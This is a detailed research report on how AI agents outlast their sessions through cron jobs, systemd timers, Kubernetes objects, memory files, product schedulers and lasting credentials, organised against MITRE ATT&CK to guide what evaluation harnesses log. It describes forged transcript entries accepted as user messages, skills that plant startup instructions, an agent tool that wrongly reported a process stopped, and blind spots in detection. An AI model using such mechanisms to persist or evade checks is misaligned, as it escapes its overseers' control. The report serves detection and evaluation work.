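# How software agents can outlast their sessions: a taxonomy of persistence mechanisms and what an evaluation harness must log

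## What does it mean for an agent to outlast its session?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools to read and write files, run commands, and send requests to other services. Someone gives the agent a task, it works for minutes or hours, and the run ends. Some of its work remains, normally by design, such as a repaired program or a booked flight. But a few kinds of leftover can have further effects later, such as a job that a computer starts every morning, a note that the next agent loads as an instruction, or a key that still gives access to an account. When a human intruder leaves such things in a network, security teams call it persistence, and MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK, lists the forms it takes. Applying the idea to agents takes some care because there is no single moment at which an agent is gone.

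### A model that keeps nothing, and the software around it

The model itself retains nothing between calls. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes it as text in, text out, with no memory and no loop. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers send Claude the full conversation with each request, and that the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. OpenAI also describes each text request as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the conversation instead. In Anthropic's version, still in beta, a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on what it calls conversation objects. In both cases the text is stored outside the model, which reads it again with each request.

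The software that does the re-sending is the *scaffold*. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and credentials, carries out the tool calls that the model proposes, and feeds the results back. *Phronix* (2026) attributes capability to the model, and reliability and memory to the loop around it. Writers disagree on what to call that loop. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the term "agent harness" is becoming more common but has no single definition. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for what executes it, but the distinction blurs because the scaffold's contents change during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms and reserves *evaluation harness* for the test infrastructure that gives an agent its tasks, records the steps and grades the result. Below,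 "scaffold" means the software around the model, and "harness" on its own means the test system.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) traces how a text predictor acquired lasting state. The first step was a loop in which the model picks each action from the results of earlier ones. A fixed interface for calling tools followed, then files and notes that later sessions load, and finally installable skills, schedules, background tasks and checkpoints. The paper checks five widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) for thirteen capabilities of this kind and finds each at least partly documented in all five, whereas no agent had scheduled execution three years earlier.

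An agent usually outlasts its session through a record and something that will read or run it. The model does not continue reasoning after the session ends. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes the continuity of a session from the continuity of an agent. In its account, an agent that moves to another server starts a new session and rebuilds its context from stored identity, memory and work records.

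### Where the state sits

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's context (instructions, earlier actions, tool results) from the state of its environment, which includes local files, running processes and data held by outside services. The location of the memory store varies between agents. Coding agents typically keep notes in files on the user's disk, while ChatGPT has its own store of saved memories, separate from the chats.

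Restoring one of these places to an earlier state does not restore the others. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a data-cleaning agent updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If the user reverts the local files, the report disappears but the database keeps the agent's changes. Rewinding the conversation does not undo the database update either, and restoring a folder does not restore the processes that were using it.

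Copies make this worse, because deleting one can leave another in place. Li and colleagues had coding agents write a note to a memory file and then deleted the file, but the text survived because the scaffold had already recorded it in the session's transcript. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and that deleting the memory leaves the mentions in past chats. A user has to delete both to remove the information.

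Many deployments connect several agents, tools and stores. An evaluation has to test this *composition* as a whole, since its behaviour may not follow from that of its parts. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a series of individually permitted calls can produce an outcome nobody permitted. This can happen through persistence. Suppose one agent is allowed to write notes but not to schedule anything, and a second agent runs every night and reads those notes. A single note from the first agent is then enough to cause nightly action.

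### Five ways for a session to end

In this report, a *session* is one bounded run of an agent on an assigned task, from first prompt to shutdown. Product documentation often uses the word differently. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, a session is the running log of everything that happened. Anthropic stores that log outside both the scaffold and the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent runs code), so that if either crashes, a replacement can continue from the last event. A session in that sense may have no natural end. Shutdown, as used in this report, can refer to at least five events, which remove different things.

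When someone closes a conversation, its context goes out of use. Files, jobs, saved memories and changes in outside services remain, and often the transcript does too.

**When the process dies**, whatever existed only in its working memory is lost. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) reports that teams of Claude Code agents then lose the teammates' processes, their shared coordination state and anything a teammate held only in its context, while in recent versions the task list stays on disk. A process can also keep running after it is reported stopped. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, the stop tool reported success in five runs out of five and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly in the same test.

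**The container is removed.** A container is an isolated environment with its own files, and many scaffolds create one for a task and remove it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI discards its data. Data stored outside a container can survive its removal. Docker's *Persisting container data* describes volumes, which are storage that outlives the container using it. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a hosted agent's session permanently removes the session's record, events, sandbox and the files it produced, but leaves memory stores, credential vaults, skills and the agent itself.

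When the host reboots, every running process ends, including the orphan that Claude Code had reported as stopped. Anything the machine starts automatically at boot runs again.

**An administrator revokes the credentials.** This only cuts off access through those credentials. The files and schedules remain, and so does any second key the agent created while the first one worked.

A small example shows how much the choice of ending matters. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check every hour whether a deployment is healthy. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* offers three ways to do it, all of them a stored prompt with a timetable:

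| What happens | Loop inside the session | Desktop task | Cloud task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Developer closes the terminal | Stops firing; most tasks return if the developer resumes the session | Still fires while the desktop app is open | Still fires |
| Computer restarts | Stops firing; most tasks return if the developer resumes the session | Survives; fires once the app is open again | Still fires |
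| Computer stays off | Does not fire | Does not fire | Still fires |

Closing the terminal stops the loop but not the other two, so an evaluator who sees the loop stop cannot conclude that the agent has left nothing running. Resuming the session can also restore the loop. Li and colleagues saw a restored task of this sort in Claude Code, but it did not fire when they ran the program without its interactive interface. A surviving record of a task is therefore weaker evidence of persistence than seeing the task run, and a harness has to test separately whether it runs.

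### Lasting changes and persistence mechanisms

A *lasting change* is anything an agent created or altered that still exists when its session has ended. Given the table above, the term is incomplete unless it specifies which ending is meant. The definition is also very broad and covers results such as a repaired program or a booked flight.

A *persistence mechanism* is a lasting change that can restart something, instruct a later run, or keep access open. It takes effect through a *trigger*, which may be a time, an event or the reading of a file. A finished report in a folder is a lasting change but not a persistence mechanism, because nothing happens until a person opens it. The same text becomes a persistence mechanism when it is in a file that the scaffold loads at startup, so the distinction depends on where the text is stored and what reads it, not on its content. Li and colleagues confirmed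 for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI that text an agent wrote to a project or user memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and that a note in the user-level file loaded in every project.

The line is somewhat blurry, because a later agent might search the folder, find the report and follow a recommendation in it. It seems reasonable to call the report ordinary output as long as nothing reads it automatically, and to reconsider when the composition includes an agent that does.

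Published counts of agents "with memory" do not establish which agents can leave such a mechanism behind. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, lists five agents with no persistent memory, including OpenHands, whereas Li and colleagues found persistent memory at least partly documented in OpenHands. Much of this difference probably comes from how each study defines memory. *Inside the Scaffold* excludes instruction files that users write, on the grounds that the agent never updates them. For persistence, it matters more whether the agent *could* write to the file, and an agent with a command line often can. All three command-line agents that Li and colleagues tested wrote to their own settings files when run in the permissive "bypass" mode, though the experiment did not establish that the programs then adopted the new settings.

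### Restarting, instructing, keeping access

The following sections sort persistence mechanisms by those three effects, a grouping introduced here and not used by ATT&CK or the works cited so far. A scheduled job or startup script restarts something. A saved memory or edited default prompt instructs a later run. A new key or account keeps access open even when no agent is running. One record can have two effects. For example, a scheduled task in Claude Code contains a schedule and a prompt, so it both restarts the agent and instructs it.

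Zhu and Cai's survey of agents that act on the world instead separates six kinds of persistence by what persists. The last column below, which relates each kind to the three effects, is not from the survey.

| Kind in Zhu and Cai | What persists | Nearest effect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Interaction persistence | The state of a conversation over its turns | Instructs, if someone resumes the conversation |
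| Task persistence | Work that can pause, resume or continue unattended | Restarts |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | Instructs |
| Skill persistence | Procedures that the agent learned and can execute again | Instructs |
| Environmental persistence | Changes in the world outside the agent's view | None in itself |
| Authority persistence | Credentials or permission to act | Keeps access |

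Environmental persistence fits badly because it is nearly as broad as "lasting change" and covers both the finished report and a scheduled job. A classification by effect can tell those two apart, which is the main reason to prefer it for detection. The survey's list is better for keeping people from treating one kind of persistence as evidence of another. Zhu and Cai cite Generative Agents, a simulation in which 25 characters kept memories and planned their days, and Voyager, which built up a library of reusable code in the game Minecraft. Neither the memories nor the code library gave its system standing permission to act.

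Zhu and Cai consider durable permission a qualitatively different risk from durable memory. An agent that repeatedly changes live systems on a schedule may encounter new policies or affect people nobody considered when the schedule was set up. Zhu and Cai therefore want durable permission to have explicit renewal conditions, revocation, budget limits and audit records. They also ask researchers to report persistence "object by object" rather than infer it from a label such as "long-term agent". The same practice suits a harness, because "the agent achieved persistence" could mean that the agent kept a remembered preference or a working administrator key.

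### Who wanted the change

An agent may make the same lasting change because the user asked for it, because an outsider induced it to, or on its own initiative.

ChatGPT's saved memories include details that the user explicitly told it to remember and others that it saved on its own as useful context. An outsider can also add to what an agent keeps between sessions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines how this can happen through skills, the installable packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A malicious skill can write into the instruction files that the agent loads at startup, and the effect usually survives removal of the skill. The agent then has no way to tell the inserted entry from one that the user wrote.

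A label inside the record doesn't necessarily establish origin either. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to saved transcripts, in the transcript's own format, and resumed the sessions. Each of the three command-line agents loaded the forgery as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. A *black-box* harness (one that evaluates actions and their effects without access to the model's weights or internal states) therefore has to establish origin from other evidence, chiefly what the user asked for and what the agent read before it made the change.

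Who initiated a change is also a separate question from whether anyone minds it. A person who turns on ChatGPT's memory has agreed in general terms to entries they didn't ask for, and may be glad of them. A change the user did request can become unwanted because they forget about it. To limit how long a forgotten loop can run, Claude Code deletes a session's recurring tasks after seven days.

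## How does intrusion detection catalogue persistence?

Security teams were looking for unwanted lasting changes long before anyone ran agents, usually without knowing who had made a change or why. One classic approach compares activity on a system with descriptions of known attacks. Antivirus software does this when it searches files for a byte sequence from a known virus. The alarms are easy to interpret, but this approach misses attacks that nobody has described yet. The other approach establishes what is normal for a system and reports departures from it.

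Dorothy Denning set out the second approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model uses audit records of who did what to which object, when, and how much computing resource it used. From these it builds profiles of normal use, such as how often a person logs in. In one version the profile holds the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of a measure, and a new value counts as abnormal if it lies outside $m \pm ds$, where $d$ sets how strict the test is. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most $1/d^2$ whatever the distribution, or 6.25% for $d = 4$. The true rate is normally much lower, but even a low rate produces many false alarms on a busy system. Denning expected a virus, for example, to show up as a rise in how often programs rewrite executable files.

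An evaluation of an agent often has no history of past behaviour to compare against, because the harness builds a fresh environment for each run. But the environment's starting contents are known exactly, so the harness can compare later states with the starting state instead.

### Checking files and startup locations

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a tool for such comparisons, in 1992. An administrator lists the files and directories to watch. For each file, Tripwire stores attributes such as size and owner, along with a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents change. A later run repeats the computation and reports any added, deleted or altered files.

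Comparing files with stored values needs no description of the attack, so it works on new attacks too. It doesn't show who changed a file or whether the change matters. Some files, such as logs, change all the time, so the administrator has to specify which attributes of which files Tripwire should ignore. Kim and Spafford advised keeping the stored values on read-only media, since an intruder who can rewrite them can make any change look normal. An agent with a command line could do the same if the stored values were writable.

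*Gatekeeper* (2004), by Yi-Min Wang, Roussi Roussev and colleagues at Microsoft Research, covers only the places on a Windows machine where software can make a program start without the user starting it. It calls these *auto-start extensibility points* and gives statistics on which of them 120 spyware programs used. The team's tool monitored these points and grouped new entries by the software that had installed them. Signatures alone were little help, because many people had knowingly installed a free program that came with the spyware, so recognising the spyware did not settle whether the machine's owner wanted it. Similarly, knowing that ChatGPT saved a memory unasked does not settle whether the user wants it.

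Autoruns, a free tool from Microsoft's Sysinternals collection, lists the programs that Windows will start automatically and where each entry is stored. It can also compare this list with a saved earlier scan. Unlike Tripwire's report, the list contains only things that could run again.

### From an attacker's aim to a recorded event

ATT&CK starts from attackers rather than the machine. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. It has separate parts for company networks and cloud services (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems (ICS). MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

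Each entry belongs to a hierarchy. The first three levels below describe the attack, and the other four describe how to notice it.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Persistence (TA0003) |
| Technique | A method that serves the aim | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the method | Scheduled Task, for Windows (T1053.005) |
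| Detection strategy | The overall approach to detecting one technique | DET0094 |
| Analytic | The detection logic for one platform | AN0258, for Windows |
| Data component | A kind of recordable event | Scheduled Job Creation (DC0001) |
| Log source | The log and event in which it appears | Windows Security log, event 4698 |

MITRE describes the aim of Persistence this way: "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold." Its longer definition covers techniques that attackers use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Restarts and changed credentials correspond to the reboot and the revoked key, two of the session endings described earlier. The definition also includes the attacker's intention, which no single log entry can establish.

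Some techniques under this tactic add a program to a startup folder, and others create an account or attach a second credential to an existing one. Power Settings (T1653) covers attackers who stop a machine from sleeping or shutting down, which prolongs whatever is already running but restarts nothing. With Implant Internal Image (T1525), an attacker alters a stored template for new machines or containers. This can give lasting access if the software that creates them is set to always use the latest template, a setting the attacker may never have touched.

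The detection half of the hierarchy is newer. MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* dates each technique's plain-text detection field to October 2018 and data components, which subdivide broader "data sources", to October 2021. Version 18, released in October 2025, introduced detection strategies and analytics, kept data components, and deprecated both the text field and data sources. *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (Kovacs, 2025) describes the strategies as high-level approaches and the analytics as platform-specific logic. The change is useful for a harness because a defender can now trace a technique to a specific event in a specific log.

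### One entry in full: Scheduled Task/Job

All major operating systems can run a program at a set date and time. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) describes how attackers use this feature to run code once or repeatedly. They may also use it to run a program under another account with more privileges. The entry applies to Windows, Linux, macOS, containers and ESXi, VMware's system for hosting virtual machines.

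MITRE files most observed uses under the sub-techniques. The Windows one, also titled *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), lists more than 150 groups, campaigns and malicious programs. Many fit the everyday idea of persistence, such as GravityRAT, which runs again every day, and BONDUPDATER, which runs every minute. But Stuxnet scheduled a job for two minutes after it infected a machine, and NotPetya scheduled a reboot for an hour after infection. Neither description of these delayed actions mentions keeping a foothold. The creation of a scheduled task is therefore evidence of the method used, but doesn't establish its purpose.

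To detect the technique, MITRE provides one strategy with five analytics, one for each platform. The Windows analytic looks for someone creating or modifying a task, followed by an unusual process that the task started. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) connects it to three data components:

- Scheduled Job Creation, through event 4698 in the Windows Security log, which records a new task. Windows writes this event only if an administrator has turned on the relevant audit setting.
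- Process Creation, through event 1 in Sysmon, a free logging tool from Microsoft.
- File Modification, through Sysmon's event 2. This match is loose, since event 2 records a change to a file's creation time and an ordinary edit does not produce it.

The analytic also has "mutable elements", fields that each defender adjusts to local conditions. One is the task's author, where an unexpected account should raise an alarm. The Linux analytic similarly refers to unusual users and non-standard intervals. Both analytics combine the two classic approaches, using a fixed pattern to detect the event and a local baseline to decide whether it is suspicious.

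MITRE's *Scheduled Job Creation* (2021) defines that data component as setting up a job that will run at a predefined time or on specific triggers. Besides Windows logs, its sources include the tables of scheduled jobs and timers on Linux and the request that creates a recurring job in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. One data component can therefore cover both a laptop and a cluster, but a harness has to collect logs from each separately.

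The Windows analytic can miss edits to existing tasks. During the SolarWinds compromise, the group APT29 altered an existing legitimate task to run its own tools. Windows records an update to a task as event 4702. ATT&CK has a data component for such changes, Scheduled Job Modification, but the Windows analytic doesn't list it, even though the analytic's description mentions modification. An older description of Scheduled Job Creation did include event 4702. *Data Components*, a changelog from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, shows that MITRE cut that description to a single sentence in version 19. A harness that logged only the three events the analytic lists would reliably record new tasks but could miss an edited one.

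### What the counts measure

MITRE published version 20 on 13 October 2026. The Enterprise counts below come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for version 18, *Updates* (2026) for version 19, and the October edition of *Updates* (2026) for version 20.

| Enterprise part | Version 18 (October 2025) | Version 19 (April 2026) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Tactics | 14 | 15 | 15 |
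| Techniques | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 475 | 479 |
| Detection strategies | 691 | 697 | 703 |
| Analytics | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |
| Data components | 106 | 106 | 106 |

In a year, MITRE added a net 11 techniques, some of them about AI, while the number of data components stayed the same. New attack methods mostly seem to leave the kinds of traces that defenders already record. This is a reason to build a harness's logs around events and add technique labels afterwards. However, the log sources inside a data component do change between versions.

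By design, each detection strategy belongs to exactly one ATT&CK technique or sub-technique. In versions 18 and 19, the number of strategies equals the number of techniques and sub-techniques combined (216 + 475 = 691, for example). Version 20 has 703 strategies, three fewer than the combined total, so nearly every entry has some detection advice, but the count doesn't measure how well that advice works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarise two case studies on this point. One examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that a rule's link to an ATT&CK technique does not reveal the depth or quality of detection. The other found that high coverage of the techniques used by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group, can hide gaps in how well the rules detect particular ways of carrying them out.

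### A technique that stopped being persistence

Hijack Execution Flow (T1574) covers ways to make the operating system run an attacker's code while running something legitimate, for instance by replacing a library that a trusted program loads. The benchmark CyberPersistBench takes the technique's Persistence label from version 17 of MITRE ATT&CK, and the label was correct at the time. MITRE's change file for version 17 places one of the technique's sub-techniques under Persistence, and MITRE's Persistence page still listed the whole technique in January 2026.

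MITRE's *Hijack Execution Flow* (2020), last modified in September 2026, now lists Stealth and Execution as the technique's tactics, and no longer lists Persistence. The Persistence label was almost certainly removed in ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, which introduced Stealth by splitting the old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

The reason is less certain. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that, according to MITRE's Kat Self, the team would use an already disruptive release for a broader cleanup. BITS Jobs, which abuses a Windows file-transfer service, would lose its Defense Evasion label because Persistence already covered its main goal, and other techniques would move to tactics such as Execution. By the same logic, MITRE may have decided that hijacking is mainly a way to run code unnoticed and that persistence is a side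 effect, but this is an inference from how MITRE treated other entries.

The behaviour did not change. The description still includes persistence as a possible use of hijacking, because the hijacked execution may recur, and its examples include SPAWNCHIMERA, malware that uses the technique to survive system upgrades. In the Mobile part, MITRE's separate *Hijack Execution Flow* entry for Android still has Persistence as its tactic. A harness that selected its checks by filtering the Enterprise part for "Persistence" would have unintentionally stopped checking for hijacked libraries in 2026.

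The boundaries between entries also change. In version 17, MITRE merged two sub-techniques of T1574 about Windows libraries because their scopes overlapped and people often confused them, as Robertson and Pennington explain. Comparing results across years therefore requires recording the ATT&CK version with each technique number. The number alone is a poor guide to whether something persists, which is a further reason to classify by effect (restarting, instructing, keeping access) and use the ATT&CK label as a cross-reference.

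### Ordering by place

In *A Taxonomy for Threat Actors' Persistence Techniques* (*Computers & Security*, 2022), Antonio Villalón-Huerta, Hector Marco-Gisbert and Ismael Ripoll-Ripoll proposed a different order, based on the *persistence point*, the place in a system on which a technique relies to persist. They argued that earlier work had analysed persistence within particular environments and had produced no suitable cross-platform model. Persistence points resemble Gatekeeper's extensibility points, but the scheme is meant to apply beyond Windows. They also meant it to be usable inside ATT&CK and to help analysts detect uncatalogued techniques.

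Ordering by place is practical for someone inspecting a system, who can use the list directly as a checklist, whereas a list of attackers' methods must first be translated into places to examine. Changes of opinion about an attacker's main purpose also affect this order less, since a startup folder stays in the same category when MITRE reorganises its tactics. However, the place alone does not show whether an entry there is harmful or whether anyone asked for it.

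### What a catalogue of observed attacks can promise

MITRE (2026) still describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations. This helps keep speculative threats out of the catalogue, and defenders can usually look up who used a technique and how. But the catalogue may be incomplete, because a method normally enters it after someone has noticed an attack, investigated it and published enough for MITRE to use. Methods that evade detection well are likely to be added late or not at all. The long list of examples under Windows scheduled tasks partly reflects how often analysts find and report them, so it is a weak guide to how common the method is.

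Cloud Application Integration (T1671) illustrates the delay. In this technique, attackers connect an outside application to a company's online services through OAuth, the standard that lets one application act on a user's behalf in another. According to Robertson and Pennington, the connection can keep working after the attacker has lost access to the account. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, but ATT&CK added the technique in version 17, in April 2025, so a check built strictly from version 16 would have had no entry by that name.

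A list of startup locations can be more complete, because someone can compile it from the operating system without waiting for an attack. Wang and colleagues described ways to discover new locations for this reason. But installed software keeps adding its own. ATT&CK already includes startup hooks in Python and add-ins for Microsoft Office, and every agent scaffold that loads an instruction file adds another location. Snapshot comparison avoids this problem within the area it covers, because it reports any difference, including kinds nobody has seen before. It misses changes in an outside service unless the harness takes a snapshot there too. A harness that finds no known persistence technique after a session should therefore report the ATT&CK version it used and the places it examined.

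## How do scheduled jobs and startup scripts run something again?

A record an agent leaves behind restarts something only if another program reads it after the session ends. That program may be the operating system's scheduler, the boot process, a login shell, the software that manages a cluster of containers, or a service run by the agent's vendor. Administrators create such records every day, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI.

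| Mechanism | Record and where it sits | Runs as | After a reboot | ATT&CK entry |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| cron | Line in a user's crontab or in a system file under /etc | The crontab's owner, or the user named in the system file | At the next due time | T1053 |
| systemd timer | Timer and service files, in a system directory or the user's home | Root or a named user; for a personal timer, its owner | At the next due time; a personal timer normally waits for a login | T1053 |
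| Windows scheduled task | XML file with matching registry entries | The account named in the task | Depends on the task's triggers | T1053 |
| Service | systemd unit, macOS property list or Windows registry entry | The account named in the record, often a powerful one | At boot, or at login for a personal service | T1543 |
| Autostart entry | Registry Run key, Startup folder or desktop autostart file | Usually the person who logs in | Usually at login | T1547 |
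| Initialization script | Line in a script that already runs at boot or login | Usually root at boot, the user at login | At boot or login | T1037 |
| Shell startup file | Line in a file such as .bashrc | Whoever opens the shell | When a matching shell next opens | T1546.004 |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Object in the cluster's database | A service account | Continues if one worker machine reboots | T1053 |
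| Kubernetes Deployment | Object in the cluster's database | A service account | The cluster replaces missing copies | Closest to T1543 |

All of these records remain after the conversation and the agent's process end. Revoking the agent's API key doesn't remove them either, because they run under a local or cluster account. If the agent worked in a container, the first seven normally disappear with it, but the two Kubernetes records remain because they are stored outside it.

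### Clocks in the operating system

cron is the traditional Unix scheduler. A background program reads the crontabs, which are text files of times and commands, and runs whatever is due. Many container images don't include that program, so a crontab line in such a container never runs.

systemd, which starts and supervises the other programs on most Linux systems, has timers that do the same job. A personal timer normally runs only while its owner has a login session, unless someone has turned on a setting called lingering for the account. A test that reboots the machine and waits without logging in could therefore see a cron job return and a personal timer fail to. Windows tasks have a similar option to run only when the user is logged on.

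All three match T1053 because the operating system runs something at a time set in the record. MITRE notes that someone with suitable credentials can also schedule a task on a remote system, so the record may be on a different machine from the one where the agent worked.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often wrote valid systemd, cron or Kubernetes files but failed to register them with the system that was supposed to run them. An unregistered file remains on disk but does not restart anything.

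### Services, login items and shell files

A service is a program that the operating system starts and manages in the background, which is why services match T1543 (Create or Modify System Process). Many service definitions also make the system restart the program if it dies, so stopping the process may have no lasting effect. To remove the service, an administrator has to disable it and delete its definition.

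On macOS, the same kind of file can define either a service or a schedule. These files are called LaunchDaemons when they apply to the whole machine and LaunchAgents when they apply to a user's login. (The "agents" in the name have nothing to do with AI.) MITRE's macOS analytic for Scheduled Task/Job covers changes to both, although they also fit T1543. Its ESXi analytic similarly covers local.sh, a startup script. One file can therefore get two technique labels, and a harness that counts labels may report two mechanisms when the agent created only one.

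T1547, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, applies to settings, such as the Windows Startup folder, that start a program at boot or login without making it a managed service. If the program crashes, nothing restarts it until the next login. T1037, Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts, applies to scripts that the system or a company network runs to prepare a machine or a user's session. An agent can add a line to such a script without creating a new startup entry. Comparing file contents before and after the session would reveal the change, even though the list of startup entries would look the same.

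Shell startup files hold commands that a shell runs when it opens. MITRE lists them under Event Triggered Execution, as T1546.004, because opening a shell triggers the commands. A line added to one of these files may never run on a server that nobody logs in to, but it may run dozens of times a day on a developer's laptop. A scaffold that opens a new shell for each command could run it repeatedly within a single session. Installers edit these files too, so a new line is weak evidence of anything unusual.

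### Containers that the cluster replaces

Kubernetes stores its instructions as objects in the cluster's database. A CronJob object contains a schedule and a description of a container, and the cluster creates a new container at each scheduled time. Deleting one of these containers doesn't prevent later runs. To stop them, someone has to suspend or delete the CronJob, or delete its namespace. ATT&CK classifies these jobs under a sub-technique of T1053.

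A Deployment specifies how many copies of a container should be running, and the cluster starts another when one disappears rather than on a schedule. It functions most like T1543, since the cluster manages containers roughly as a service manager manages programs.

An agent with permission to create either object can do so without changing any files in its own container. A harness that compares only those files would then miss the object, even if the cluster kept starting new containers for months.

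### The job runs, but does the agent return?

At best, each of these records guarantees only that some program starts again, and that program could be a backup script rather than an agent. For an agent to return, the job has to start software that can reach a model, give the model a prompt and any earlier state the task needs, and supply working credentials. The agent may need separate credentials for the model and for the systems it acts on.

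Suppose a developer sets an API key as an environment variable in a terminal, starts an agent there, and asks it to check a project's dependencies every morning. The agent adds a crontab line that starts the agent program at 07:00 with a prompt to check the dependencies. The developer then closes the terminal.

At 07:00 cron runs the line. According to *crontab(5)*, the Linux manual page for crontabs, cron itself sets a few environment variables: the shell, the user's name and the home directory. The API key is not among them, because it existed only in the terminal that the developer closed. The agent program starts, finds no key and exits with an error. The system log shows that cron ran the job, and a process monitor shows the agent program starting, but no request has reached a model. *The job has fired and the agent has not returned.*

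The same crontab line can bring an agent back on one machine and fail on another. The crontab documentation hosted by UCLouvain gives a short default list of directories in which cron looks for programs. If the agent program is installed elsewhere and the crontab line doesn't give its full location, the program will not start. If it does start and the developer's credentials are in a file in the home directory, the program can probably find that file and the agent will return. A harness that supplies credentials differently from the way real users do may wrongly report that an agent returns, or that it doesn't.

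The effect of missing state is less clear-cut than that of a missing key. A prompt to check the dependencies works without any memory of the earlier conversation, but a prompt to continue yesterday's investigation probably does not. A model can reply to both, so a harness needs to look at what the new run was able to do as well as whether a model replied.

Some agent products record these failures separately. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes the scheduler in Hermes, an agent that people can run on their own machines. Before a run, the scheduler checks the configuration, including whether the necessary key is available. If the check fails, the scheduler marks the job "blocked_config" and doesn't start the agent. OpenClaw's *How automations work* covers another self-hosted agent, which users reach through chat apps. OpenClaw counts a failure of the model or its provider as a job error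 and disables the job after repeated errors.

A crontab line that starts an agent every morning will continue to do so after an administrator revokes the agent's key, although each run will fail. If someone later puts a working key in the same place, the agent will run again, even though nobody has changed the schedule.

### Schedulers inside agent products

Agent products increasingly include their own schedulers, which supply the model and credentials as well as the prompt. This prevents most of the failures in the crontab example.

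| Scheduler | Where the job record sits | What must be running | What can stop it without a deletion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code loop | With the session; in one configuration, a project file | Claude Code, and idle | Expiry after seven days |
| Claude desktop task | Prompt in a file on disk; schedule kept separately | The desktop app, on a computer that is awake | A permission prompt stalls the run |
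| Claude cloud task | The user's claude.ai account | Nothing on the user's machine | 72 hours without a GitHub connection; a paused subscription |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | The user's ChatGPT account | Nothing on the user's machine, unless the task needs local files | Inactivity; a pending approval; an archived or deleted chat |
| OpenClaw automation | A database on the host machine | OpenClaw's Gateway process | Repeated errors; archiving the session it belongs to |
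| Hermes cron job | A file on the host machine | The Hermes gateway, or a timer on Nous Research's servers | Reaching its repeat count |

All of these match the behaviour described in T1053, but a task in a ChatGPT or Claude account doesn't fit any of the platforms listed in that entry, which are operating systems, containers and ESXi.

The rules also change quickly. In March 2026, *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) described loops that expired after three days and vanished when the terminal closed. The limit is now seven days, and according to Anthropic, resuming a session restores unexpired loops except those whose intervals Claude chooses as it goes. A test result for a product scheduler therefore needs to include the product's version as well as the date.

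When a user deletes a Claude desktop task, the file containing its prompt stays on disk, according to Anthropic. That file doesn't contain the schedule, so the leftover prompt has no trigger. A harness that searched for prompt files would mistakenly count the deleted task as live.

OpenClaw shows how one scheduler can depend on another. Its jobs run inside the Gateway, a background process. The Gateway runs under systemd on Linux or as a LaunchAgent on macOS, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The operating system therefore has one startup record for the Gateway, normally created at installation. The agent can add any number of jobs to the Gateway's database without changing that record, so tools that list startup entries would show no change.

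The database distinguishes scripts from agents. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* specifies that each job has exactly one kind of payload: a system event, an agent turn, a command or a script. OpenClaw runs script jobs without starting an agent turn. A harness can use the payload type as a first indication of whether an agent will return, although a command job might still launch some other agent.

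**Heartbeats** are recurring prompts sent into an existing conversation. In Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat keeps the conversation's full context, whereas a Hermes cron job starts a fresh session with only the agent's saved memory. Both can survive a gateway restart, but in a chat app, resetting or switching conversations clears the heartbeat and leaves the cron job in place. OpenAI's coding product had the same split by May 2026. OpenAI's *Automations* distinguishes thread automations, which return to one conversation, from standalone automations, which start fresh each time. OpenClaw's *Automations* page instead points users to a migration from heartbeat monitoring to ordinary scheduled jobs.

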